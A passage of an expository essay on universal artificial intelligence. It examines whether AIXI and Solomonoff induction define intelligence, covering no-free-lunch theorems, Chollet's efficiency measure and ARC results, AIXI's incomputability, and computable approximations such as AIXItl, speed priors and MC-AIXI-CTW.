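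Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this reply with evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They prove their own no-free-lunch theorem, in which learning from random data is impossible because such data are almost never compressible. For instance, with a million random binary labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can almost never achieve a log loss more than about 1 per cent below that of guessing.

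Goldblum and colleagues then trained neural networks on real datasets, including images and tables, and used them to compress the labels. The total size is the network's remaining log loss plus the size of the compressed network and the code to run it. For most of the datasets, this total was far smaller than a plain list of the labels. For the image datasets, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. Networks designed for images even did well on tables of airline delays and advertising clicks that they had rearranged into pictures, which suggests that different kinds of data share some structure.

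This is good evidence that the uniform average does not describe the problems people work on. The sample is biased, though, because people tend to collect and share datasets where they expect to find a pattern.

Another no-free-lunch theorem, which involves no averaging, states that for every learner there is some task on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. The theorem resembles Putnam's. Compressibility does not refute it, and Goldblum and colleagues accept it. They argue that its practical relevance depends on which problems arise, and that neural networks favour the kind of structure that real problems tend to have. If so, one learner could do well at nearly everything people care about without being universal, but its success would depend partly on a fact about the world that no theorem establishes.

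Replacing the uniform average with Solomonoff's prior gives some algorithms an advantage, but Lattimore and Hutter call what they can prove "extremely weak". In their proof, the learner has seen all but a fixed number of the items, and the learner's advantage comes only from guessing that the remaining labels are 1 when every label so far is 1.

They get stronger results for a learner that picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples, if the true rule is simple and the examples are well chosen. Take the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight will find them all labelled 0, conclude that every string is labelled 0, and get the other eight wrong. With a random selection of examples, it would very probably find the true rule. Raw data often resemble the first eight strings more than a random selection, because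 a learner sees what is nearby first.

### Looking for a natural machine

Much of this dispute would go away if one reference machine were clearly the right one. The obvious candidates are ordinary programming languages. Neth shows that in Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Lattimore and Hutter expect the machine's quirks to stop mattering in problems like the one with four-bit strings once there are more than about a thousand items, at least for "natural" machines. But people designed Python to make common tasks easy to write, so a learner that uses it starts with some human experience of the world rather than from nothing. That may be an excellent reason to choose it.

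Another idea is to use the smallest universal machine, but a machine's size can be measured in different ways, such as by the number of rules in its table or the length of its description in some language. Different measures can favour different machines, so one would still have to choose a measure.

Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the need to choose one either. Young proves that any such average with computable positive weights is a Solomonoff prior for some universal machine. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the bounds on error arbitrarily large.

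Sterkenburg leaves open whether someone will find a convincing argument that one universal machine is the most natural, though he thinks such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". The theorems can't provide one, because they hold for every universal machine.

Young's own proposal is a learner that starts with weights on all universal machines and updates them on a collection of sequences, much as a language model trains on many documents before it meets a new one. A machine gains weight if the earlier sequences were simple on it. The total extra loss over the collection has a fixed limit, which depends on the initial weights, so a poor starting point doesn't add the same loss again for every new sequence. The thousand-bit penalty from the earlier illustration would hardly matter if it were spread over a million documents. By then, however, the learner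 would predict the next document well largely because of what it had learned from the others.

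## The view that intelligence is the efficient use of limited resources and prior knowledge

Other critics accept the theorems about AIXI but deny that they describe intelligence. In their view, a learner needs intelligence because its time, memory and experience are limited. An agent with unlimited computation can find the best action by brute force, so it does not need some of the abilities people usually call intelligent, such as judging which possibilities deserve attention.

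### Too little knowledge and too little time

The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", as quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has limited memory and processing time, works in real time, and handles tasks whose content was not specified before the system was built.

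AIXI faces tasks that nobody specified in advance, but it has unlimited time and memory. A chess player with two minutes left has to decide which moves are worth considering, and on Wang's definition, making that decision well is a large part of being intelligent. AIXI never has to make it, because it can examine every line of play. A system can also adapt in Wang's sense, making the best possible use of its resources and knowledge, and still fail, whereas the Legg–Hutter score counts only the reward.

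The definition has the awkward consequence that a machine with ample time and memory for a task doesn't count as intelligent, while a machine running the same program on the same task with limited time and memory does. Wang's supporters could answer that no real machine has enough time and memory for everything it might face.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), and his former student Khurram Javed defend a similar claim, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the hypothesis is that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Javed and Sutton expect this to remain true even as computing power grows exponentially.

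Suppose a courier can remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets. Even if the city never changes, the courier does best by learning the streets around today's deliveries and forgetting last week's, because the whole map doesn't fit in memory. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns this into two requirements for a test environment: extra capacity should always help, and the best possible finite agent should never stop learning.

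This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, which limits a learner's total error in any computable world. The city is computable, but the theorem applies to a learner that can hold every hypothesis at once. A smaller learner, such as the courier, may keep making errors forever.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and say they are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts their hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. If the latter is right, training on enough varied data would lead a model towards the process that generates reality, and it could then handle the real world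 without further learning. Neither hypothesis has been proven, and researchers have built successful systems based on each.

Defenders of AIXI reply that an ideal can be a useful guide even if it is unreachable. Hutter himself calls incomputability the model's "major drawback", and Genewein and colleagues treat universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. The reply is reasonable if real learners differ from the ideal only in degree. But Wang's definition implies that they differ in kind, because unlimited computation removes the problem that intelligence exists to solve. The best evidence for the reply would be a practical method derived from the ideal that works under tight limits.

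### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may contain only its programmers' knowledge.

Training data can hide a lack of intelligence in the same way. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for each of a huge number of game situations and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, ordinary players found reliable ways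 to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. In outline, the formula is

intelligence = the average, over the tasks in the scope, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

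Value is how much we care about the task. The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough, and call it the solution. *Priors* are the fraction of the solution's information that the system already contained before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it received during training, measured as a fraction of the same length. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that is still missing if one has the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. (The full formula also averages over the different courses that training might take.)

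Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3, and both start with priors of 0.2. The fast learner needs experience of 0.4, so its ratio is 0.3/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.5. The slow learner needs to receive the same information three times, which counts as experience of 1.2, so its ratio is 0.3/(0.2 + 1.2), or about 0.21.

A giant table of AIXI's early actions can get a Legg–Hutter score close to AIXI's without learning anything, which is a weakness of that score. Chollet's formula avoids this problem. The table would do very badly on those tasks by his measure, because it contains the solutions from the start and has nothing left to generalise.

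Chollet objects that the Legg–Hutter score places every kind of intelligence on one absolute scale. He thinks human intelligence is far too specialised for that. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, perhaps because they evolved to navigate. But they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which helps with many sports but not with surviving on Venus. He concludes that a test of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and proposes the range that matters to humans.

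Chollet's measure and the Legg–Hutter measure both depend on human decisions. Chollet weights each task by the value people place on it, while the Legg–Hutter weights depend on the choice of reference machine, which is a less visible decision.

Chollet also questions whether the simplest explanation of past data is the best preparation for the future. In his example, a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The very short rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

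This shows that the shortest rule can fail, but not that it usually does. If the true rule had been "positive numbers are true", copying the nearer label would have been wrong. Solomonoff's predictor is also less vulnerable to this failure than a learner that keeps only the shortest rule, because it gives some weight to every rule that fits the data and can shift towards the longer rule when −0.1 arrives.

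Computing time does not appear in Chollet's formula, so a program that learned from very few examples would not score lower for taking a billion years to do it. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but regards efficient use of information as the most useful target for research. Wang rules out unlimited computation, whereas Chollet objects to systems that owe their skill to built-in knowledge or huge amounts of data. A Solomonoff-style learner, which starts with little built-in knowledge and wastes none of its data, might therefore do rather well by Chollet's measure.

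The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett raises a problem for any measure based on program length. A program does nothing until an interpreter runs it, so its complexity depends partly on the interpreter. This is the reference machine problem again, and it means that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a choice of interpreter.

Bennett's objection also applies to Chollet's formula. Chollet notes that changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant, but the terms in his formula are fractions of a solution's length, and many solutions are short. Suppose the solution is "flip the picture from left to right", which takes 200 bits on one machine and 10 on another with a built-in flip instruction. The 190-bit difference is 95 per cent of the longer program, so changing the machine could greatly change the measured priors, experience and difficulty.

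### What infants and animals start with

A foal can walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned much from experience. Chollet draws on developmental psychology to argue that human minds also begin with a good deal of structure. According to the theory of *core knowledge*, associated with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, infants expect objects to hold together, continue to exist and affect each other only by contact. They also expect some things to be agents with goals, and have a sense of small numbers, distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another. Other animals, especially primates, share much of this knowledge.

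Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list of these assumptions. But he argues that people can learn quickly because of them, and he draws on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner with no assumptions cannot generalise. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related argument by the psychologist Gary Marcus that robust AI must combine what it learns with systematic structure, in which parts fit together according to rules, and that purely data-driven methods have fundamental trouble achieving this.

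One reply is that evolution itself learned from data. Animals whose nervous systems handled objects badly left fewer descendants, so knowledge of objects could become innate without a designer supplying it. Innate knowledge is therefore compatible with the claim that raw data are enough in principle, if we count the whole history of life as the learner.

This reply is sound, but the critics' practical point still holds, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. Chollet adds that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that affect survival and stay stable for a long time. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it can store at most six billion bits, and much of that has nothing to do with the mind. Innate knowledge must therefore be fairly compact, even though acquiring it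 took so much time and so many animals.

A second reply is that innate knowledge is just a choice of prior, and its compactness supports this reply. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to write down everything that an infant assumes about objects, agents, numbers and space. By dominance, a Solomonoff learner without these assumptions would incur at most about 10,000 extra bits of log loss. That is negligible over years of video, but not when the data run to only a few thousand bits.

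### Puzzles with a few examples each

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that supplies very little data. It is a collection of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives an average of 3.3 pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, remove stray dots, or slide a red shape until it touches a blue one. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to produce the second one from scratch, with every cell correct.

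Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old rules isn't enough. Chollet tried to make the rules depend only on core knowledge, without language or cultural symbols, so that people and machines could compete fairly. A typical grid has about 90 cells, each in one of ten possible colours, which comes to about 300 bits. A whole puzzle contains a little over 2,000 bits, so a learner missing 10,000 bits of relevant assumptions could not count on making up for them within one puzzle.

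The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and often combined two or more rules in a single puzzle. Most people can still solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve ARC-AGI-1 with almost no earlier experience. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. It starts afresh on every puzzle, without training on the practice puzzles. It adjusts itself to make the description of the current puzzle as short as possible, counting both the information in the network and the corrections needed to reproduce the known grids. It also fills in the missing grid, which is its answer. CompressARC solves 20 per cent of the evaluation puzzles and, according to Chollet, Knoop and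 colleagues (2026) in *ARC Prize 2025*, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor.

Searching for the shortest description is a practical method related to Solomonoff's prior, so CompressARC is good evidence that the ideal can guide real methods. It also shows that some of the puzzles can be solved without any learned knowledge. But the network's design has prior knowledge built in. It treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which is a useful assumption for these puzzles but would be a poor one for reading text.

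AlexNot contains much more hand-written knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes this 2026 system, which has no neural network. It repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs to find ones that compress the example grids. Hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035.

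Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot costs less than one five-thousandth as much per puzzle and solves about half as large a share, but it was tested on public puzzles that its makers could have inspected. When Case and Danger combined it with the previous year's winning neural system, the two systems together scored 31.53 per cent on the competition's leaderboard. AlexNot, which is hand-built, apparently solves some puzzles that the neural system misses.

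CompressARC's 20 per cent and AlexNot's 13 per cent come from different tests, and AlexNot's is much harder. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch on the practice puzzles and on the evaluation puzzles with their answers hidden. The network scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test.

The best scores are now far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the competition results of 4 December 2026, in which four teams passed 85 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system, which uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Several copies of the model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another step checks and revises their answers.

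| System | Main source of knowledge | Test | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network design; no earlier training | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | About 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor |
| Vakde's network | Practice puzzles, and evaluation puzzles without answers | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | 67 cents in total |
| AlexNot | Hand-written detectors | ARC-AGI-2 | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
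| Frieder's system | Large-scale training, then further training for the task | ARC-AGI-2 | 87.22% | 12 hours on four graphics processors |

### Built-in knowledge against learned knowledge

In 2019 Chollet recommended that developers build core knowledge into general AI systems by hand. The ARC results suggest that this helps when computing power is scarce but isn't necessary for a high score. Frieder's system gets most of its knowledge from a language model's training, and it solves several times as many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as AlexNot. As recently as March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* cited large neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC as evidence against them, but that evidence no longer holds.

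Other things changed besides training, however. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Writing a program and testing it on the examples also supplies some of the systematic structure that Marcus asked for, although the model learned to program from data. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, more than the 2025 winner. So a fairly small network can solve some of these tasks without a language model's knowledge.

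A score of 91 per cent also does not measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, because his formula divides by priors and experience. ARC limits the number of examples in each puzzle, but not what a system learned before it saw them. A large language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and code, and developers can train it further on puzzles they generate. Vakde excludes such systems when he describes ARC as still unsolved for data efficiency. Costs also vary widely, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

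The successes of large models support part of each side's case in the argument about raw data. They show that a learner can acquire something that functions like core knowledge from a stream of symbols, without a programmer building it in. But people wrote most of that stream, and what they wrote already contained much of the same knowledge.

The newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, also bears on Wang's point about limited memory. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent when the surrounding software preserves its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The model's training is the same in both cases, so the 30-point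 difference comes from how the system stores and uses what it has already worked out. AIXI would not have this problem, because it retains its whole history and can recompute everything at each step.

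## How far AIXI is from computable, and what its computable versions achieved

AIXI can recompute everything at each step because its definition places no limit on computation. No computer, however powerful, could run it exactly, because Solomonoff's prior depends on facts that no program can work out in general. The claim that only computing power is missing can therefore apply only to substitutes for AIXI. Researchers have designed several, including one that learned to play simple games on an ordinary workstation.

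### Why no program can calculate the prior

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, we could build it into a larger program that checks its own code. The larger program would run forever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "runs forever", so the check would be wrong either way.

Solomonoff's prior runs into this *halting problem* because M(x) is a sum over all programs whose output begins with x, and a program that has not printed x yet may still do so. For example, a program could search the odd numbers for one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, and print a 1 if it succeeds. It counts towards M(1) only if such a number exists, which running the program could confirm but never rule out.

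If we knew the exact value of M(1), we could find out whether the search program ever prints a 1. Suppose the program is 200 bits long, so that printing a 1 would contribute 2^(−200) to M(1). We could run all programs in parallel and add up the contributions of those that have printed a 1, until the total was less than 2^(−200) below M(1). If the search program had still printed nothing by then, it never would, because its contribution would push the total above M(1). We could use the same method to find out whether any given program halts, by adding an instruction to print a 1 when it stops. A program that could calculate M(1) to any accuracy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. We could calculate M exactly for the toy machine earlier only because we already knew what all its instructions did.

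### Degrees of incomputability

Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter (2015) ranked the versions of Solomonoff's prior by this difficulty in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, and did the same for agents in a companion paper, *On the Computability of AIXI*.

M(x) is the easiest to approximate. If we run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) each time one finishes printing x, the total rises toward M(x) and gets as close as we like. The total is always a lower bound, but we have no matching upper bound, so we never know how much further it will rise.

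Predictions are only limit-computable, because each depends on comparing two such totals, and either may still rise. Suppose the programs found so far give x1 and x0 a weight of 1/64 each, so the rescaled probability of a 1 is 50 per cent. Then a slow three-bit program finally prints x1, and the probability jumps to 90 per cent. Much later, a two-bit program prints x0, and the probability drops to 35 per cent. The estimate may stay the same for a trillion steps between jumps, so a long period without change doesn't show that it has settled.

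We can work out in advance how many steps will give a thousand correct digits of π, but we cannot do the same for the accuracy of an approximation to M. If we could compute how long to wait for programs of each length, we could solve the halting problem by waiting that long. The necessary wait must therefore grow faster than any computable function. Leike and Hutter call a limit-computable procedure an "anytime algorithm" because we can stop it at any time and take its current answer, although we get no estimate of the error.

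The version of the prior that includes only programs that produce an infinite string is even harder to compute. On some reference machines, no algorithm can make successive guesses that converge to the prior's values. We can see when a program halts, but no amount of watching shows that a program will keep printing forever.

AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine, by a version of Putnam's argument for agents. If a program could run AIXI, an environment could use it to compute AIXI's next action. The environment could give no reward as long as the agent took that action, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first did anything else. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from continuing to take the predicted actions. Since this environment has some weight in AIXI's mixture, a different action would have a higher expected reward. AIXI would therefore take that action, which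 contradicts the assumption that the program runs AIXI.

Requiring exact optimality adds another difficulty, because two actions may be equally good. Suppose the estimated values of the left and right levers both approach 0.5. The left lever may be ahead after a million steps and the right lever after two million, and the program may never establish that they are tied. Either lever would be an optimal choice, but proving that requires proving the tie. The difficulty disappears if we accept any action whose value is within some small margin of the best.

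That is enough to make AIXI limit-computable if it plans for a fixed lifetime. An endless future adds another obstacle, because Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the 0.01, and to do so it has to determine which worlds last forever. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which makes near-optimal actions limit-computable even with an endless future.

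| What we want to know | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| The prior, M(x) | Approach it from below |
| The probability of the next symbol | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| A near-optimal action, with a fixed lifetime or the revised definition | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| The exact optimal action, in the same cases | Nobody has shown that guesses can always settle |
| A near-optimal action, with an endless future and the original definition | On some reference machines, not even that |

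The abstract of *On the Computability of AIXI* states that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation". The proofs establish this only for the last row. They also show that even near-optimal actions can be very hard to find. On one reference machine that Leike and Hutter construct, the agent sometimes has to choose between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 1/2 in every later cycle. The risky one gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle if a particular program halts, but otherwise the world eventually ends. Any policy that is always within 1/9 of the optimum makes the right choice, so it solves the halting problem.

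AIXI is incomputable because it doesn't know its environment. If the agent is given a computable environment that never stops producing observations and rewards, and a computable rule for discounting later rewards, a program can find a near-optimal action and halt, though it may take an extremely long time.

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. This is a weak requirement, because a procedure that gave nonsense for a trillion years and the right answer from then on would meet it.

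### AIXItl, which limits time and length

Hutter's own computable substitute is AIXItl, where t is a limit on running time and l is a limit on program length. Its candidates are programs that output an action in each cycle, together with a rating, which is an estimate of the reward to come if the program stays in charge. A bad program could simply output a huge rating. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if it can prove that the program never overrates itself, meaning that the rating is never higher than the program's expected reward under AIXI's mixture. It works as follows:

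1. Before it starts, it goes through every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs of at most l bits that have a valid one.
2. In each cycle it runs all these programs for up to t steps. A program that doesn't finish in time gets a rating of zero.
3. It takes the action that comes with the highest rating, receives an observation and a reward, and returns to step 2.

Hutter proved that the winning rating is always at least as high as the rating of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. If some program of l bits could act as intelligently as a person and justify its actions in this way, AIXItl would match it by this standard without anyone having to write that program.

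Choosing each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would take about 40 million years to choose one action. Even those limits are far too tight to be useful, because 100 bits is about twelve characters of text and a modern processor gets through 1,000 steps in about a millionth of a second. Searching through all proofs of up to 1,000 bits takes far longer, roughly 10^307 steps, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

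AIXItl would also ignore a program that acts well if nobody could prove that it does. A chess program might beat every human player, for example, but its provable rating would be close to zero if nobody could prove anything useful about its future results. AIXItl may switch programs in the middle of a game too, and a program may do badly if it has to continue another's strategy.

### A prior that charges for time

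AIXItl cuts every program off at the same point. A *speed prior* instead reduces a program's weight as its running time grows. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out how well such priors predict and what they cost. In their own variant, the weight of a program that prints x is

2^(−length in bits) / number of steps it takes to print x.

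Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Running for a billion years at 10^18 steps a second, instead of finishing in a single step, lowers the weight as much as adding about 115 bits.

This lets us stop with a known error. After we run every program for T steps, the slower ones together can add at most 1/T to the total, whereas with M a single slow program could still add a great deal.

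The guarantee is slightly weaker in return. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the data and takes n² steps to print the first n symbols. The speed prior then gives those symbols a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n², so the total log loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits, or about 140 bits after a million symbols. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most 140 mistakes, compared with at most 100 for Solomonoff's predictor. When the data involve chance, the extra loss over n symbols can grow roughly like the square root of n log n. These results cover only sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. To rely on them, we have to assume that the world can be computed fairly quickly.

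The speed prior itself takes a very long time to compute. A string of n symbols may have a probability of only about 2^(−n), so T has to be larger than 2^n for an error of 1/T to be small by comparison. The number of programs to run can grow exponentially with T. Filan and colleagues prove that their prior is computable in doubly exponential time. A quantity that grows like 2^(2^n) passes 10^300 when n is 10. Schmidhuber's original version needs only exponential time, but Filan and colleagues left open how well it predicts data that involve chance.

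No method can compute the predictor's predictions in polynomial time. If one could, Putnam's recipe would produce, also in polynomial time, a sequence that the predictor always got wrong. That would contradict Filan and colleagues' theorem, by which the predictor makes only a logarithmic number of mistakes on a sequence computable in polynomial time.

### The agent that learned Pac-Man

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) gave up on considering all programs. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, keeps AIXI's overall structure, in which a planner uses the predictions of a Bayesian mixture, but replaces each part with something an ordinary computer can run.

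It computes the mixture by *context-tree weighting*. The hypotheses are trees that predict the next bit from the last few. One tree might look only at the previous bit, while another looks one bit further back if the previous bit was a 1. Each tree counts how often a 1 and a 0 have followed each context. If three 1s and no 0s have followed, it gives another 1 a probability of (3 + ½)/(3 + 1), or 87.5 per cent. Bigger trees get less weight, as longer programs do in Solomonoff's prior. Roughly 2^(2^D) trees look back up to D bits, which is too many to list, but they share most of their branches, so the method can update the exact mixture over all of them in about D steps per bit.

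The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It samples possible futures from its own model, tries promising actions more often, and averages the rewards. In Pac-Man it sampled 500 futures, looking four moves ahead. A full search would have covered up to 2 × 10^31 futures, because each move has four possible actions and up to 2^24 combinations of observation and reward.

Veness and colleagues tested it on eight small games and a version of Pac-Man. It started without the rules of any of them. After training, they turned off random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 moves. The table gives the resources that it needed to play at or near the best possible level. (The scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared across games.)

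| Game | Main difficulty | Training moves | Search time per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | All positions look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Some positions look the same | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Unreliable clues about which door hides a tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | As above, but the agent must listen sitting down and stand up to open a door | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
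| 4 × 4 grid | All positions look the same | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | Many board positions | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | An opponent with one slight habit | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Hidden cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

It matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners in all eight games. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search, which planned several moves ahead, with a planner that only compared first moves, most scores hardly changed, but the score in Extended Tiger fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

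The agent needed long training for such simple games. It took five million moves to master Kuhn poker, which has a deck of three cards, and half a million to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random.

Pac-Man was much harder. The agent had to eat pellets in a 17 by 17 maze while four ghosts chased it, and it couldn't see the whole maze or the ghosts' exact positions. Each cycle, it received 16 bits describing the walls around it, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, how close food was by smell, and whether a power pill was in effect. The game has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knew the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience and more search. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable, and it sometimes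 moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight.

Its short memory may help explain the erratic behaviour. It could look back 96 bits, and each cycle of Pac-Man takes 26, so it had no access to anything more than four moves ago.

The agent also learned "from scratch" only in a limited sense. It started without the rules and received only bits, but a designer had already reduced the game to facts about walls, ghosts and food. Veness and colleagues also chose the memory length, planning depth and rate of random exploration separately for each game. The agent needed random exploration because, unlike AIXI, it could not plan far enough ahead to work out when information is worth having. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

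### Whether only computing power is missing

More recent designs try to avoid the heavy computation that planning requires. Veness and colleagues had already found that the agent did better in the cheese maze if it learned to predict which actions its search would choose and used those predictions to guide its simulations. Self-AIXI makes self-prediction central. According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), it keeps a mixture of policies, gives more weight to those that predict its own actions well, and gradually improves its estimates of how good each action is, without an exhaustive search. AIQI, the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, rounded down to one of M levels, instead of predicting observations. With 100 levels and a total between 0 and 1, the rounding error is always less than 0.01.

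Both agents are guaranteed to act nearly optimally eventually, but the guarantees don't limit how long that takes. Removing the search over futures also doesn't remove the computation needed for learning. A mixture over every computable hypothesis runs into the halting problem again, so somebody has to choose a smaller set of hypotheses to make it computable.

Hutter's claim in 2009 that "only" computational problems remain is therefore true in principle but of little practical help. AIXItl is a complete, finite algorithm that a big enough computer could run. But at l = 300 there are already more programs to run than atoms in the observable universe, and nobody expects a program with human-level abilities to fit into 300 bits. No known kind of hardware will be fast enough to make up the difference.

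MC-AIXI-CTW is better evidence for the theory, because it shows that AIXI's combination of a mixture and a planner can work on a real machine. However, it worked because context trees are limited enough to be updated very quickly. More computing power would let the agent search further ahead and remember more, but a longer memory creates more contexts, and the agent has to learn the odds in each one from experience. Veness and colleagues warn that if an environment requires a large tree, the agent will need "prohibitive amounts of experience". Solomonoff's predictor could learn a short rule that depends on observations far in the past from much less data, since its hypotheses include the program for that rule. In this case, using context trees to save computation increases the amount of data the agent needs, and a faster computer running the same algorithm would not fix that.

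Genewein and colleagues write that further progress depends on "the right algorithms" as well as on computation and data. None of the designs described here provides an algorithm that is both general and practical to run. Networks trained to imitate Solomonoff induction are another attempt to find one.

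## Whether watching is enough, or a learner must act and explore

Even with unlimited computation, AIXI could keep a false belief because, like any agent, it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly believes that a door leads nowhere, it may never open the door, and so never see anything that corrects the belief. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next symbol whatever it guessed. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 1 per cent still finds out whether it rains.

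Solomonoff's guarantee therefore covers only part of what an agent needs to know. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy while following it, but generally not the rewards of actions it doesn't take. This means AIXI can act badly even when it correctly predicts everything it sees.

### A belief that the agent never tests

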